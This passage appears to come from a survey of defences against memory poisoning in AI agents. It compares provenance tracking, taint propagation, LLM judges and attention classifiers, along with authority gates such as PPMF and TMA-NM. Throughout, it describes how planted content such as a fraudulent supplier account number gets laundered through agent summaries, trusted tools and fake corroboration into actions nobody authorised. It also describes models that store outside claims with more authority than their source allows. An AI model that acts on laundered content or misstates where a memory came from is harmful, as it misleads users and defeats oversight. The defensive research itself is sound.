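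Records that nobody can erase may also conflict with a customer's right to have their data deleted. MemLineage's log contains only a hash of each entry's identifier and signature, so a company could erase the text and leave the tombstone. MutMem keeps every memory, including suspected poison, and the only way to erase anything is a signed purge of the entire store.

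## How can descent be followed through the agent's own summaries?

MemLineage's record has one field for an entry's parents and another for how strongly each parent influenced it. Both are easy to fill in when the agent copies a note, because the copy has a single parent, but much harder when a model reads ten emails and four old entries and writes one new sentence.

### Why there is no exact rule

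Taint tracking is an exact way to follow untrusted data through ordinary software. The tracker marks the data when it arrives and copies the mark to every value the program computes from it. This works because the code specifies which inputs go into each calculation.

No code shows what happens inside a language model. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that a model can paraphrase a passage until no phrase of the original remains. A source can also change what the agent does without any of the source's text appearing in the result. For example, if an email posing as company policy makes the agent forward later messages to an outside address, the forwarded messages contain nothing from that email.

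Most language models move information between words through a mechanism called attention. For each word it writes, the model gives every earlier word a weight, which determines how much it draws on that word. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention, but that neither strong nor faint attention to an input settles whether the model used it. Part of a model can attend strongly to a passage and pass nothing on. In one constructed example, an input received about two billionths of the attention, yet changing it reversed the output.

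Another idea is to remove an input and see whether the output changes. This fails when two inputs contain the same information. If two emails give the same new account number, deleting either one leaves the summary unchanged, so the test misses both. When Xu, Li and colleagues added two extra copies of a passage to their prompts, a removal test ranked the real source above an irrelevant passage only 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

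A memory system therefore has to estimate each source's influence or assume the worst.

### MemLineage's graph

Ouyang and Hou represent the memory store as a graph. Each entry is a node. An edge runs from a parent p to a child c if p was in the model's context when the agent wrote c. Each edge has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the child. The system then computes the child's trust level:

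trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). The term in square brackets equals 1 if a parent's weight is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the new entry gets the least trusted level among the parents whose weight is above τ.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and the agent merges its note about the supplier's new account (level 3) with an older entry about payment terms (level 0). If the note has a weight of 0.5 and the older entry 0.6, the merged entry gets level 3, and the gate can stop a payment based on it. If the note's weight were 0.2, the merged entry would get level 0, and the system would fully trust an account number that came from a stranger's email.

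Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem called Untrusted-Path Persistence about this rule. If p₀ → p₁ → … → p_k is a path of entries in which p₀ has level 2 or higher and every edge has a weight above τ, then p_k also has level 2 or higher.

The proof is by induction. The first entry has level 2 or higher by assumption. Each edge on the path is above the threshold, so each entry's level counts towards the next entry's maximum. A maximum can't be lower than any of the values it is taken over, so if one entry has level 2 or higher, the next one does too. Every entry on the path therefore has level 2 or higher.

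This is correct, but the hard part is ensuring that every weight is above the threshold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attribution method will give a real ancestor a high weight, or that the runtime will record the edge at all. Ordinary bugs can also lose edges. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on a deployed memory system, describes a consolidation step that rebuilt each merged entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance not on the list. The developers now have an automated test that checks whether provenance survives a merge.

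### Long chains and thresholds

An agent may summarise a summary several times, and a single low weight can break the trail. To study this, Ouyang and Hou assumed that the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each rewrite:

w_k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

The first five weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. It survives all five only if τ is below 0.216. Raising the threshold τ makes the system more lenient, because a source then needs more influence to pass on its label.

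The paper recommends a τ of at most 0.10 for five rewrites and at most 0.30 for three. These are lower than the formula requires because Ouyang and Hou tried only seven values of τ, including 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The recommended values are the largest ones tested that worked. The exact limits are just under 0.216 and just under 0.441. (The paper's introduction also says that a test with one rewrite would suggest a limit of 0.30, but in its own results 0.50 worked too.)

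The shrinking weights came from a script, and real weights may not behave this way. Each weight compares a child with its direct parent, and a fifth summary may depend on the fourth just as much as the second did on the first. Some systems do build in a decline. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that compares the meaning of each new sentence with passages in its possible sources. The system multiplies its confidence in a source by that similarity, so the confidence falls as the agent keeps rewriting the content.

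### Counting everything in the context

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent in the context a weight of 1. Ouyang and Hou call this method Coarse. It needs no extra computation, and it can't miss an ancestor as long as the runtime has recorded the whole context. In their tests, the untrusted label survived at every chain length for every threshold below 1.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues for this kind of coarse tainting on the grounds that no general procedure can decide whether a piece of content influenced a model's later decisions. It therefore treats everything the model writes after seeing untrusted content as tainted until an outside procedure clears it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents with persistent memory, similarly gives a model's output the combined restrictions of all its inputs.

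The drawback is over-tagging. If an irrelevant newsletter is in the context when the agent saves a note from the user, the note is tagged as untrusted, and so is everything the agent later derives from it. Security researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can end up with every label, which makes the labels useless. It suggests recording how much information an output carries about each labelled input. MemLineage's weights have a similar purpose.

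*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep among groups of agents that pass data to one another. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Better layouts reduced label creep but didn't eliminate it, which follows almost directly from the set-up because nothing could remove a label. The simulation also didn't use a language model, so it provides little evidence of how many of the labels were unnecessary.

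Xu, Li and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They examined model calls in more than 2,000 groups of related open-source repositories and found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Coarse tainting would have been right about most of those inputs, but an agent that loads dozens of emails and old entries probably uses a smaller share of them.

Even a few unnecessary labels can block a lot of work if the gate judges the whole context at once. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A gate that treated the whole context as tainted blocked all 13, while one that checked each argument's origin separately allowed nine to go ahead in some form.

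PPMF, from Xu and colleagues, reduces over-tagging without using weights. It limits each claim in a summary to the authority of the least authoritative source supporting it. In the merged supplier entry, the account number would be untrusted because it came from the email, while the thirty-day payment term would keep the authority of the older entry. But the system still has to work out which source supports which claim.

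### Asking a second model

MemLineage can optionally use a second language model to read the new entry and its candidate parents and score each parent's influence from 0 to 1. Because this judge may read hostile text, the system gives it the candidates as quoted data and tells it not to follow any instructions they contain. Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with a script in their threshold tests, so those results don't measure a real judge's accuracy.

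Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested real models in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* In a simulated supply chain, an agent stored conclusions it drew from facts about suppliers, ports and factories. Another model, acting as a judge, then named each conclusion's parents, the memories that supported it. One judge found 69% of the true parents, and 21% of the parents it named were wrong. A second judge found 78%, and 18% of its choices were wrong. Following the links recorded by the first judge reached 68% of the real descendants in the shallowest chains but only about half in chains with five levels.

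Most of the missing links were unimportant. The judge tended to keep the parents that supported a conclusion and leave out those that counted against it. When a source fact turned out to be wrong, tracing the lineage found 95% to 100% of the stored conclusions that needed correcting. Tracing a random graph with the same numbers of right and wrong links found only about two thirds.

This is encouraging for the supplier example, because the email supports the stored account number. However, the conclusions in the main test followed simple logical rules, and the wrong facts were ordinary errors rather than attempts to mislead the judge.

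Judging can also be expensive. Xu, Li and colleagues had large models read the full prompt and output to decide whether one input had affected the output. Each decision used about 10,400 tokens, took about 12.9 seconds and cost about $0.041, so checking ten possible parents of one entry would cost about $0.41. Smaller models with shorter prompts can do it for much less.

LMLineage avoids the extra model call by comparing embeddings. On 63 to 70 sentences from each of three language models, it identified the right type of source 66% to 79% of the time. It found 60% to 86% of the sentences that came from the web, so a gate that relied on it alone would miss too many untrusted ancestors.

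NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, first looks for copied or paraphrased text. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action if one source had contained neutral text instead. In 400 test scenarios, it caught 93.5% of the cases in which an untrusted source had affected a sensitive action, and 92.1% of its alerts were right. Cai and colleagues compare it with FIDES. On a measure that combines the two rates, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522. FIDES is a weak baseline, because half the scenarios were such cases and flagging every scenario would have scored 0.667.

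### Reading the model's attention

MemLineage's third option adds up the model's attention to each parent while it writes the child. This needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models don't provide. The paper lists the method among those it evaluates, but its discussion section leaves testing it to future work. As written, the sum can be greater than 1, so it would need scaling before it could serve as a weight.

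Sightline, a tool built by Xu, Li and colleagues, shows that attention can help identify which inputs a model used if another program learns to interpret it. An open model processes the recorded prompt and output once. Sightline measures how strongly each of the model's attention heads (the components that compute attention) focuses on each input while processing the output. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, learns which patterns indicate that the model used an input. Sightline sets the classifier's threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of the inputs that mattered.

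With that share set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% and correctly discarded 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no effect. Reading one call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. An open model could also read another model's recorded calls, on average about as accurately as each model read its own. So the method should also work for closed models.

In a test on an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels when the allowed share of misses was raised to 5%. A gate that blocked actions with untrusted labels stopped all 34 hostile actions.

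These are the best results for any of the methods, but they have limits. Three language models labelled the examples, so the accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with model judges. Sightline did, however, find all 476 inputs whose influence was certain because the output repeated a unique planted value. The guaranteed miss rate assumes that new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has no reason to write text like that. Misses also add up along a chain. If each step independently loses 1% of the true ancestors, about 5% of five-step trails will break.

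The figures in the table come from different tests, so they give only a rough comparison.

| How the system sets weights | Extra cost | Missed ancestors | Over-tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in context counts | None | None, if the runtime records the whole context | Every unused input; 12% to 14% of inputs for Xu, Li and colleagues |
| A second model judges | At least one model call per write | 22% to 31% of parents for Chae and colleagues | 18% to 21% of the named parents were wrong |
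| A trained classifier reads attention | 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call | About 1% at the strictest setting tested | 34% to 56% of unused inputs kept their labels |

### When no parent is strong enough

MemLineage trusts an entry by default when no parent's weight is above τ. Ouyang and Hou defend this by arguing that the system shouldn't assign an entry an untrusted ancestor without evidence. But low weights may also mean that the judge made a mistake or that someone misled it.

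A low edge weight may mean that the judge was offline, because the program assigns one when the connection to the judge fails. Under the normal rule this is unsafe, although the paper describes it as a safe response. If the weight is below τ, every entry written during the outage becomes trusted, whatever it came from.

The fail-closed alternative is to treat an entry with no strong parent as untrusted. This prevents an outage from clearing entries as trusted, but causes more false alarms. It also doesn't help with the merged supplier entry, where the old payment terms may count as a strong, trusted parent while the note from the email has a weight too low to count. Ouyang and Hou scripted a case of this kind with τ at 0.3. The gate stopped the hostile action when the untrusted parent had a weight of 0.5, but let it through at 0.2.

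Under a stricter setting, any untrusted parent with a weight above zero passes on its label. This stopped the action at 0.2 and allowed all four harmless workflows that Ouyang and Hou tried. But none of those workflows used untrusted material in a sensitive action, so they were a weak test for over-tagging. If a judge gives every parent at least a small score, this setting has the same effect as coarse tainting, with the added expense of the judge.

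### How MemLineage did against attacks

The main evaluation tested three defences against three kinds of attack. In the first, modelled on AgentPoison, an outsider adds entries without a recognised signature. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, poisoned records of experience enter through a legitimate route and carry the agent's own signature. In the third, which Ouyang and Hou call sleeper-via-derivation, the agent summarises an outside document and acts on the summary in a later session. The table gives the attack success rates.

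| Defence | AgentPoison-style | MemoryGraft-style | Sleeper-via-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures and a log | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped one of the three attacks. In the other two, the agent itself had signed the entry, so the problem could be detected only by checking the entry's parents.

These headline figures come from a scripted harness. The attacks used fixed text and no language model made any decisions, so each result could only be 0% or 100%. Ouyang and Hou got identical results in 1,000 repeat runs, which shows only that the program is deterministic. MemLineage also used the Coarse method in these tests, so the results show that keeping parent links works, but not whether a system can estimate influence.

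MemLineage was the only configuration in the paper's main table that stopped all three attacks. The paper describes it as the only one tested that did so, but two other defences also stopped all three in a later comparison. One withheld stored memories from the agent, which also broke all four harmless workflows. The other treated the whole context as tainted and left all four working.

Ouyang and Hou also ran the two-session case of the vendor's document with live models. The table shows how many runs had the agent send the unauthorised email, with 95% intervals for the underlying rate.

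| Model | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 20 (11% to 47%) | 0 of 20 (0% to 16%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 10 (6% to 51%) | 0 of 10 (0% to 28%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The results favour the defence, but the intervals overlap for both models that sent the email. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference between two and zero could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email, so its results provide no evidence about the defence.

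A separate test with GPT-5.3-Codex added MemLineage's gate to AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. Of six banking attacks, one succeeded without the gate and none with it. When the agent was set up to trust records returned by its tools, all six succeeded without the gate and again none with it. These runs test the gate but not the lineage graph, because AgentDojo has no memory between sessions, and the trust labels came from the benchmark's own answers.

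## Can an untrusted origin be hidden, and what prevents it?

MemLineage can block a payment to the attacker only while its graph still connects the account number to the email. If something makes the number appear to come from the user, the agent or a trusted tool, the gate won't block the payment. Security researchers call this laundering. It can also happen without an attacker, for example when an assistant stores a colleague's suggestion as the user's own decision. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the general failure authority collapse and uses "laundering" only when somebody exploits it.

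### Three routes

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes three ways for content to lose its untrusted origin:

- The agent summarises it. The agent reads something from outside and writes a note in its own words. The note's author is the agent, and the text may not mention the source. This is what happened to the supplier's merged entry.
- A trusted tool repeats it. A company may trust its contact database, but if the database takes details from incoming emails, a lookup returns the attacker's account number as the database's own answer.
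- Several untrusted sources appear to agree (manufactured corroboration).

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by repeating planted content against A-MemGuard, a defense that relies on agreement among memories. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 36% with three paraphrased copies of the content and 68% with five.

### How often a summary hides its source

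Xu and colleagues, who designed PPMF, measured the first route. In each case, a model read outside content and wrote a memory, and an agent used that memory in a later task. They counted a memory as laundered if it presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, the laundering rate was between 95.8% and 100% for all six models that wrote memories.

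A laundered memory doesn't always lead to a successful attack. On the same cases, the agent took the unauthorised action 5% to 49% of the time. The paper's headline rate on 30 synthetic attacks is 93.3%, for memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, but its full results include 100% for Llama 3 8B. All six writers were small open models from 2023 and 2024, and they weren't instructed to keep track of sources.

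Newer models are less likely to store a claim with more authority than its source allows, but partly because they store less. Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversation histories. The histories in each pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from real memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave the claim more authority than its source allowed, and the remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. The average rate was 17.8%, ranging from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

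Most of the other combinations also left out many claims. Only 26.0% of the unauthorised claims reached memory, and about two thirds of those gained authority on the way. For GPT-5.5, the share was nearly half. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, the laundering rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. A simple additional instruction to record who made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it lowered the rate to 9.9%.

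Rewriting seems to be the cause, rather than storage or search. In the *Manufactured Confidence* test about a colleague's promotion, a store that kept the original wording never turned the remark into a confident fact, while Mem0 and LangMem always did.

After laundering, an agent can't distinguish the two histories in a pair. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models laundered memories without labels, and the models took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the matching legitimate action 49.4% of the time. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message each memory came from, and ordinary code labelled the memory according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. With these labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of completed legitimate tasks hardly changed (139 without labels and 140 with them).

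### No more authority than the weakest source

PPMF limits each claim to the authority of its least trusted source, a rule that Xu and colleagues call non-amplification. For a claim q in a memory m,

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim, and auth is the level of authority. The levels, from lowest to highest, are:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system

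MemLineage's propagation rule is similar, but takes the maximum because higher numbers mean less trust. In PPMF, a claim can be trusted more than its sources only if the platform records an event, such as the user's confirmation, for the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

To apply the rule, PPMF has to find out which memories support a proposed tool call. It does this with fixed code instead of a language model:

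1. If the call cites particular entries, those entries are its support.
2. Otherwise, PPMF puts the call's arguments into a standard form and looks for entries whose metadata contain the same account, address, file or other target.
3. If several entries match, it keeps them all and uses the lowest level among them.
4. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, every entry that the agent retrieved counts as support.

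For the supplier's invoice, the account number in the payment call matches the merged entry. That number came from the email, so its level is external. A payment needs the level "user confirmed", so PPMF refuses it until the user confirms this account. An older entry that the user confirmed for something else can't authorize the payment, because it doesn't contain the number.

PPMF handles the second route the same way, by giving a tool's output the lowest level among the tool and the data it used. If a trusted tool reads an outside email, its output is treated as external data.

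No unauthorised high-risk action got past PPMF in any test with correct labels. This is less informative than it sounds, because the gate requires a recorded confirmation for high-risk actions, and all the legitimate actions had one while none of the attacks did. The results show that the code follows the rule and that the rule doesn't depend on which model wrote the memory. The comparison with an undefended agent is also uneven. On the AgentDojo cases with Qwen2.5-14B's memories, PPMF allowed all 24 legitimate actions, while the undefended agent completed one. A gate can only refuse actions, so the improvement must come from the different memory records that PPMF used.

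The rule also covers only what goes into a call, not why the agent made it. A planted note might lead an agent to pay a genuine supplier twice. The user would already have confirmed the account number, so a gate that recorded confirmations only as present or absent, as in these experiments, would probably allow the second payment. Xu and colleagues suggest limiting confirmations by amount and time.

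### Malleability

Louck gives a general account of why some defences fail against laundering. Suppose a defence D gives each memory x a label, and the labels run from untrusted through agent to trusted. Let t be any sequence of steps along the three routes, without real approval from the user or a trusted source. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t,

D(t(x)) > D(x)

A defense is malleable if laundering a memory can raise the trust label the defense gives it. For example, a text scanner is malleable if it rejects a supplier's email but accepts the agent's summary of that email. A defense is non-malleable if D(t(x)) ≤ D(x) for every memory x and every sequence of transformations t, where D(x) is the label the defense assigns to x.

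The paper then states three theorems about a small model of an agent's memory, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The model is written in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can check every state they can reach. Under the model's security rule, an entry of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the entry or the user freshly authorises the action.

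- T1: a gate that decides from an entry's text, or from a lineage link that depends on the text, is malleable and can break the security rule. The checker found a three-step example in which the agent stores untrusted content, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- T2: if the system doesn't fix an entry's origin when it writes the entry, the rule can also be broken. Within the model, fixing the origin at that point is therefore necessary.
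- T3: a gate that uses the fixed origin, and makes exceptions only for the two kinds of approval, obeys the rule in all 3,270 reachable states.

T1 depends heavily on how the model represents a paraphrase. In the model, paraphrasing can change both the text and the link to the source, so a gate that relies on either can fail. T1 doesn't cover lineage systems in which paraphrasing can't change the link.

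The 3,270 states cover only a very small memory, so Louck adds an inductive argument. The checker starts from every state that satisfies the security rule and some bookkeeping conditions, including unreachable states, and confirms that no single step leads to a violation. Louck then argues by hand that memory size makes no difference, because writing only fills an empty slot, paraphrasing changes nothing that the gate reads, raising an entry's authority requires two confirmations, and the gate allows an action only if the security rule permits it. There is not yet a fully machine-checked proof that covers every memory size.

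The argument is convincing mostly because the gate checks the same rule that it is proven to enforce. The difficult part is giving the gate the correct origin for every entry, which the model assumes has already been done.

### How TMA-NM grants authority

When the runtime writes a memory entry, TMA-NM, the system built on these theorems, fixes what that entry may do. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, and the agent's own notes can inform an answer. Outside content can do neither by itself, though Louck allows ordinary answers to mention it along with its source. Entries derived from untrusted data inherit its untrusted origin, and so does a tool's output when the agent passes the tool untrusted data.

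Before a consequential action, the gate takes the value that matters, such as the account number, and goes through these steps:

1. If the value doesn't come from an untrusted entry, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, allow it.
3. If the user has freshly authorised exactly this action, allow it and cancel the authorisation so that nobody can use it again.
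4. Otherwise, refuse.

The authorisation in the third step covers the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a single-use random number. If the account number changes after the user approves the payment, the authorisation no longer matches. This authorisation is more precise than PPMF's confirmations, and it would stop the second payment to the genuine supplier if that payment depended on an untrusted value.

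For the second step, two sources are independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same data. The company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank might qualify. No number of emails would qualify, because none of them is a trusted source.

Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled only one. With two independent sources, it succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third confirmation stopped it. If the two sources shared a domain, the attack also succeeded 67% of the time against a system that only counted sources, but never against one that checked their domains. It is unknown how often two suitable sources exist for an ordinary payment. When they don't, the user has to confirm the payment.

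### Results on eight models

The main benchmark compares TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.1. The paper calls these frontier models, but they date from 2024 and 2025. The first two columns of figures show attack success rates averaged over the models. The laundering rates are also averaged over the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
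|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scores the text | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Follows lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracks labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each route, so the true attack success rate in this setting is probably below 2%. But the rival defences are fixed rules that Louck wrote to represent each type of system; Louck did not run MemLineage itself. The text-scoring rule accepts entries that look harmless, as the benchmark's laundered entries do, so it works no better than having no defence. The lineage rule accepts entries that have lost the link to their source, and in the benchmark, laundering through a summary or a tool removes that link. Its 47% matches the average if it stops nothing on those two routes and everything on the third.

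In contrast, TMA-NM receives the true origin of every entry. The table therefore shows what follows from each rule if its assumptions hold. It doesn't show how often a real lineage system would lose a link, or how often a real runtime would give TMA-NM the wrong label.

A test with Mem0 is closer to real use because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. Across six models, attacks succeeded in half of the 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended agent. The labels survived because TMA-NM keeps them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrites.

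Li and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, got much worse results for TMA-NM. On MPBench, with four models, their version of TMA-NM kept the attack success rate between 0.5% and 2.7%. But the agent could then recall only 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 71.5% to 79.5% without a defence. Most of those requests arrived together with outside content, so TMA-NM withheld the user's words as well.

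Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer endorses planted content, while Louck promises only to prevent consequential actions. Li and colleagues' version of TMA-NM also withheld outside content from answers. When they restricted only security-relevant values, which is closer to Louck's design, the attack success rate was 39.4%. MemLineage did poorly on the same measure, with rates of 8.3% to 45.4% depending on the model, because it too restricts only actions. Neither result shows that the two systems would have let a fraudulent payment through.

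### Does the objection to lineage hold?

Louck argues that MemLineage is malleable because hostile text could persuade its judge to give every parent a low weight, a risk that Ouyang and Hou acknowledge. The objection is right when a judge assigns the weights, and also when the agent itself declares each entry's parents.

T1 doesn't apply to summaries when the runtime records every parent. MemLineage's software can record whatever the agent last retrieved as the parents of the next entry, and the Coarse method gives each parent full weight. Neither step uses the wording, so a paraphrase can't remove the link.

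However, the software keeps only the most recent set of retrieved entries. If the agent reads the email, looks up something else and then writes its note, the email would apparently not be among the note's parents. To fix this, the runtime would have to record everything in the context, but this would also add more unnecessary labels.

TMA-NM also needs a lineage record, because it can't pass an email's low authority on to a note without knowing that the note came from the email. Louck accepts that a lineage system would be secure if laundering couldn't raise its origin labels, but counts such a system as an instance of TMA-NM. On summaries, the two sides therefore differ mainly in terminology.

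The objection is stronger for trusted tools. Louck tested a stricter lineage rule that blocks an action whenever the link is inconclusive. The rule cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time because the link to the tool was real. Recording that link more reliably doesn't help, so the runtime also has to record what went into the tool.

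TMA-NM does this for data that the agent passes to the tool, but not for data that the tool fetches. Suppose the agent sends a harmless query to the company's contact database, and the database returns a number it took from an outside email. Because the query was trusted, TMA-NM will also trust the answer if the database is on its list of authoritative tools. MemLineage has a category for tools whose output is authentic but may contain an attacker's content, and the database belongs in it. Both systems depend on somebody classifying the database correctly.

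| Route | MemLineage with a judge | MemLineage recording the whole context | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | Fails if the judge gives the source a low weight | Label survives | Label survives if the runtime knows the sources |
| Trusted tool | Depends on the tool's label | Depends on the tool's label | Covers what the agent passes in, but not what the tool fetches |
| Apparent agreement | Agreement doesn't raise trust | Agreement doesn't raise trust | Only independent trusted sources count |

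Louck also says, too strongly, that MemLineage offers no way for legitimate outside information to support an action. MemLineage can refer the decision to the user through its gate, but it lacks TMA-NM's automatic approval when two independent sources agree.

### What every design has to assume

Like TMA-NM, the other systems depend on correct channel labels that the attacker can't change. Li and colleagues tested their system under that assumption with attacks rewritten to claim more authority. The rewriting raised the attacks' success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

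The systems also rely on approvals reflecting what the user intends. If an assistant offers to remember a web page's recommendation and the user agrees, Li and colleagues' system gives the recommendation the user's authority. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation.

Corroborating sources may not be independent, and this is hard to check from outside. Someone in the accounts department might copy the new number from the supplier's email into the supplier register. The register, a trusted source, would then confirm the attacker's account, even though it only repeats the number from the email. TMA-NM's ban on shared data would exclude the register only if the runtime could trace where the register got the number, so the register would need a record of origin too.

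## What should a system do with a trust label, and what does it cost?

Suppose the runtime has labelled the supplier's email as untrusted, and the label is still attached after the note and the merge. The runtime can use the label to rank the entry lower in memory searches, show the label to the model next to the entry, or have a gate check the label before a payment. Each of these might stop the attacker's account number. But an email from a genuine supplier that changes banks gets the same label, so each also has a drawback when nobody is attacking.

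### Ranking entries by trust

Karunanidhi's memory layer, Aegis, uses trust in its ranking. For a query q, it gives each entry m the score

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · prior(m) + other terms

Here sim measures how close the entry is in meaning to the query, and prior is a number for the entry's trust level, which is 0 for an untrusted entry and 0.7 for one from the user's own conversations. The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The other terms cover factors such as the entry's age.

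Suppose a trusted and an untrusted entry differ only in trust and similarity, and the untrusted one is closer to the query by Δ. The trusted entry stays ahead as long as

w_s · Δ < w_t · 0.7, or Δ < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with a weight of 0.60 on similarity (w_s) and 0.15 on trust (w_t), so trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. Karunanidhi's planted entries reused the wording of the questions, which made their similarity to the query 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. The trust-weighted ranking therefore barely raised accuracy, from 0.300 to 0.317, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80).

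Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raises the limit to 0.544, and tested them on three versions of the memory store.

| What had the untrusted label | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted entries | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| The planted entries and many harmless ones that no answer needed | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
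| The entries containing the answers, with nothing planted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The 0.7000 figure looks better than it should because the ranking also removed harmless entries that could only have distracted the reader model. In the last version, no entry containing an answer reached the reader model for any of the 120 questions. The model usually declined to answer, which is at least safer than making something up.

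A genuine email about a supplier's new bank account is like those entries, because nothing else in the store contains the new number. If the system ranks strongly by trust, the agent would probably find the supplier's old account and pay into that.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any weight strong enough to suppress a well-worded attack would also suppress genuine outside information. This is plausible, but Karunanidhi tested only two weights, and the weight that would just offset a gap of 0.32 lies between them.

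The proposed alternative is to limit how many places untrusted entries can take. If the runtime retrieves 15 entries, it might reserve a few places for untrusted ones, however low they score, and never give them more. An attacker couldn't fill the context, and a genuine email could still get in. Karunanidhi hasn't built this. The limit would have to be very tight, because the planted entries in the original attack did all that damage with only three of the 15 places. Planted entries would also compete with genuine emails for the reserved places, and their wording would give them an advantage.

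### Showing the label to the model

The runtime can instead leave the search unchanged and tell the model how far to trust each entry. Zhan and colleagues tested this with the paired histories from their study of laundering, in which a claim comes either from the user or from a source that can't authorise the later action. The table gives averages over seven models.

| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Legitimate actions taken |
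|---|---|---|
| The memory alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| A general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| A memory whose text mentions its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| A memory with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| A memory with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the models act less often in both cases. An explicit label let them tell the two cases apart, and it worked much better than naming the source in the text. The exception was GPT-5.4 mini, which took the forbidden action 33.1% of the time with the label alone, while none of the other six models exceeded 1.7%.

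Li and colleagues also found that the benefit of a visible label depends on the model. When their system, SAFE-Mem, withheld entries that a request wasn't allowed to use, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with GPT-5.6-terra and 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. When it showed those entries with a label instead, the rates rose to 6.2% and 19.6%.

### Visible labels and enforced labels

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared visible and enforced labels on the same tasks. Each run simulates 60 sessions of a back-office assistant that deals with 20 invented companies and must know details such as where to send a company's payments. The user states 20 of these details directly, and another 15 genuine ones arrive only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email.

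The test also includes 30 planted items. Ten supply a detail the user never gave, ten contradict one the user did give, and ten are standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. One to 40 sessions later, the user makes a request that depends on the same detail. Each of the six models was run five times, for a total of 150 planted items per model.

The model proposes what to store and what to do, and the runtime carries it out under one of three conditions:

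- **No defence.** Entries have no label or source.
- **Labels shown.** The model sees each entry's trust label and source documents, but nothing stops it from acting on an untrusted entry. Untrusted entries expire after 20 sessions.
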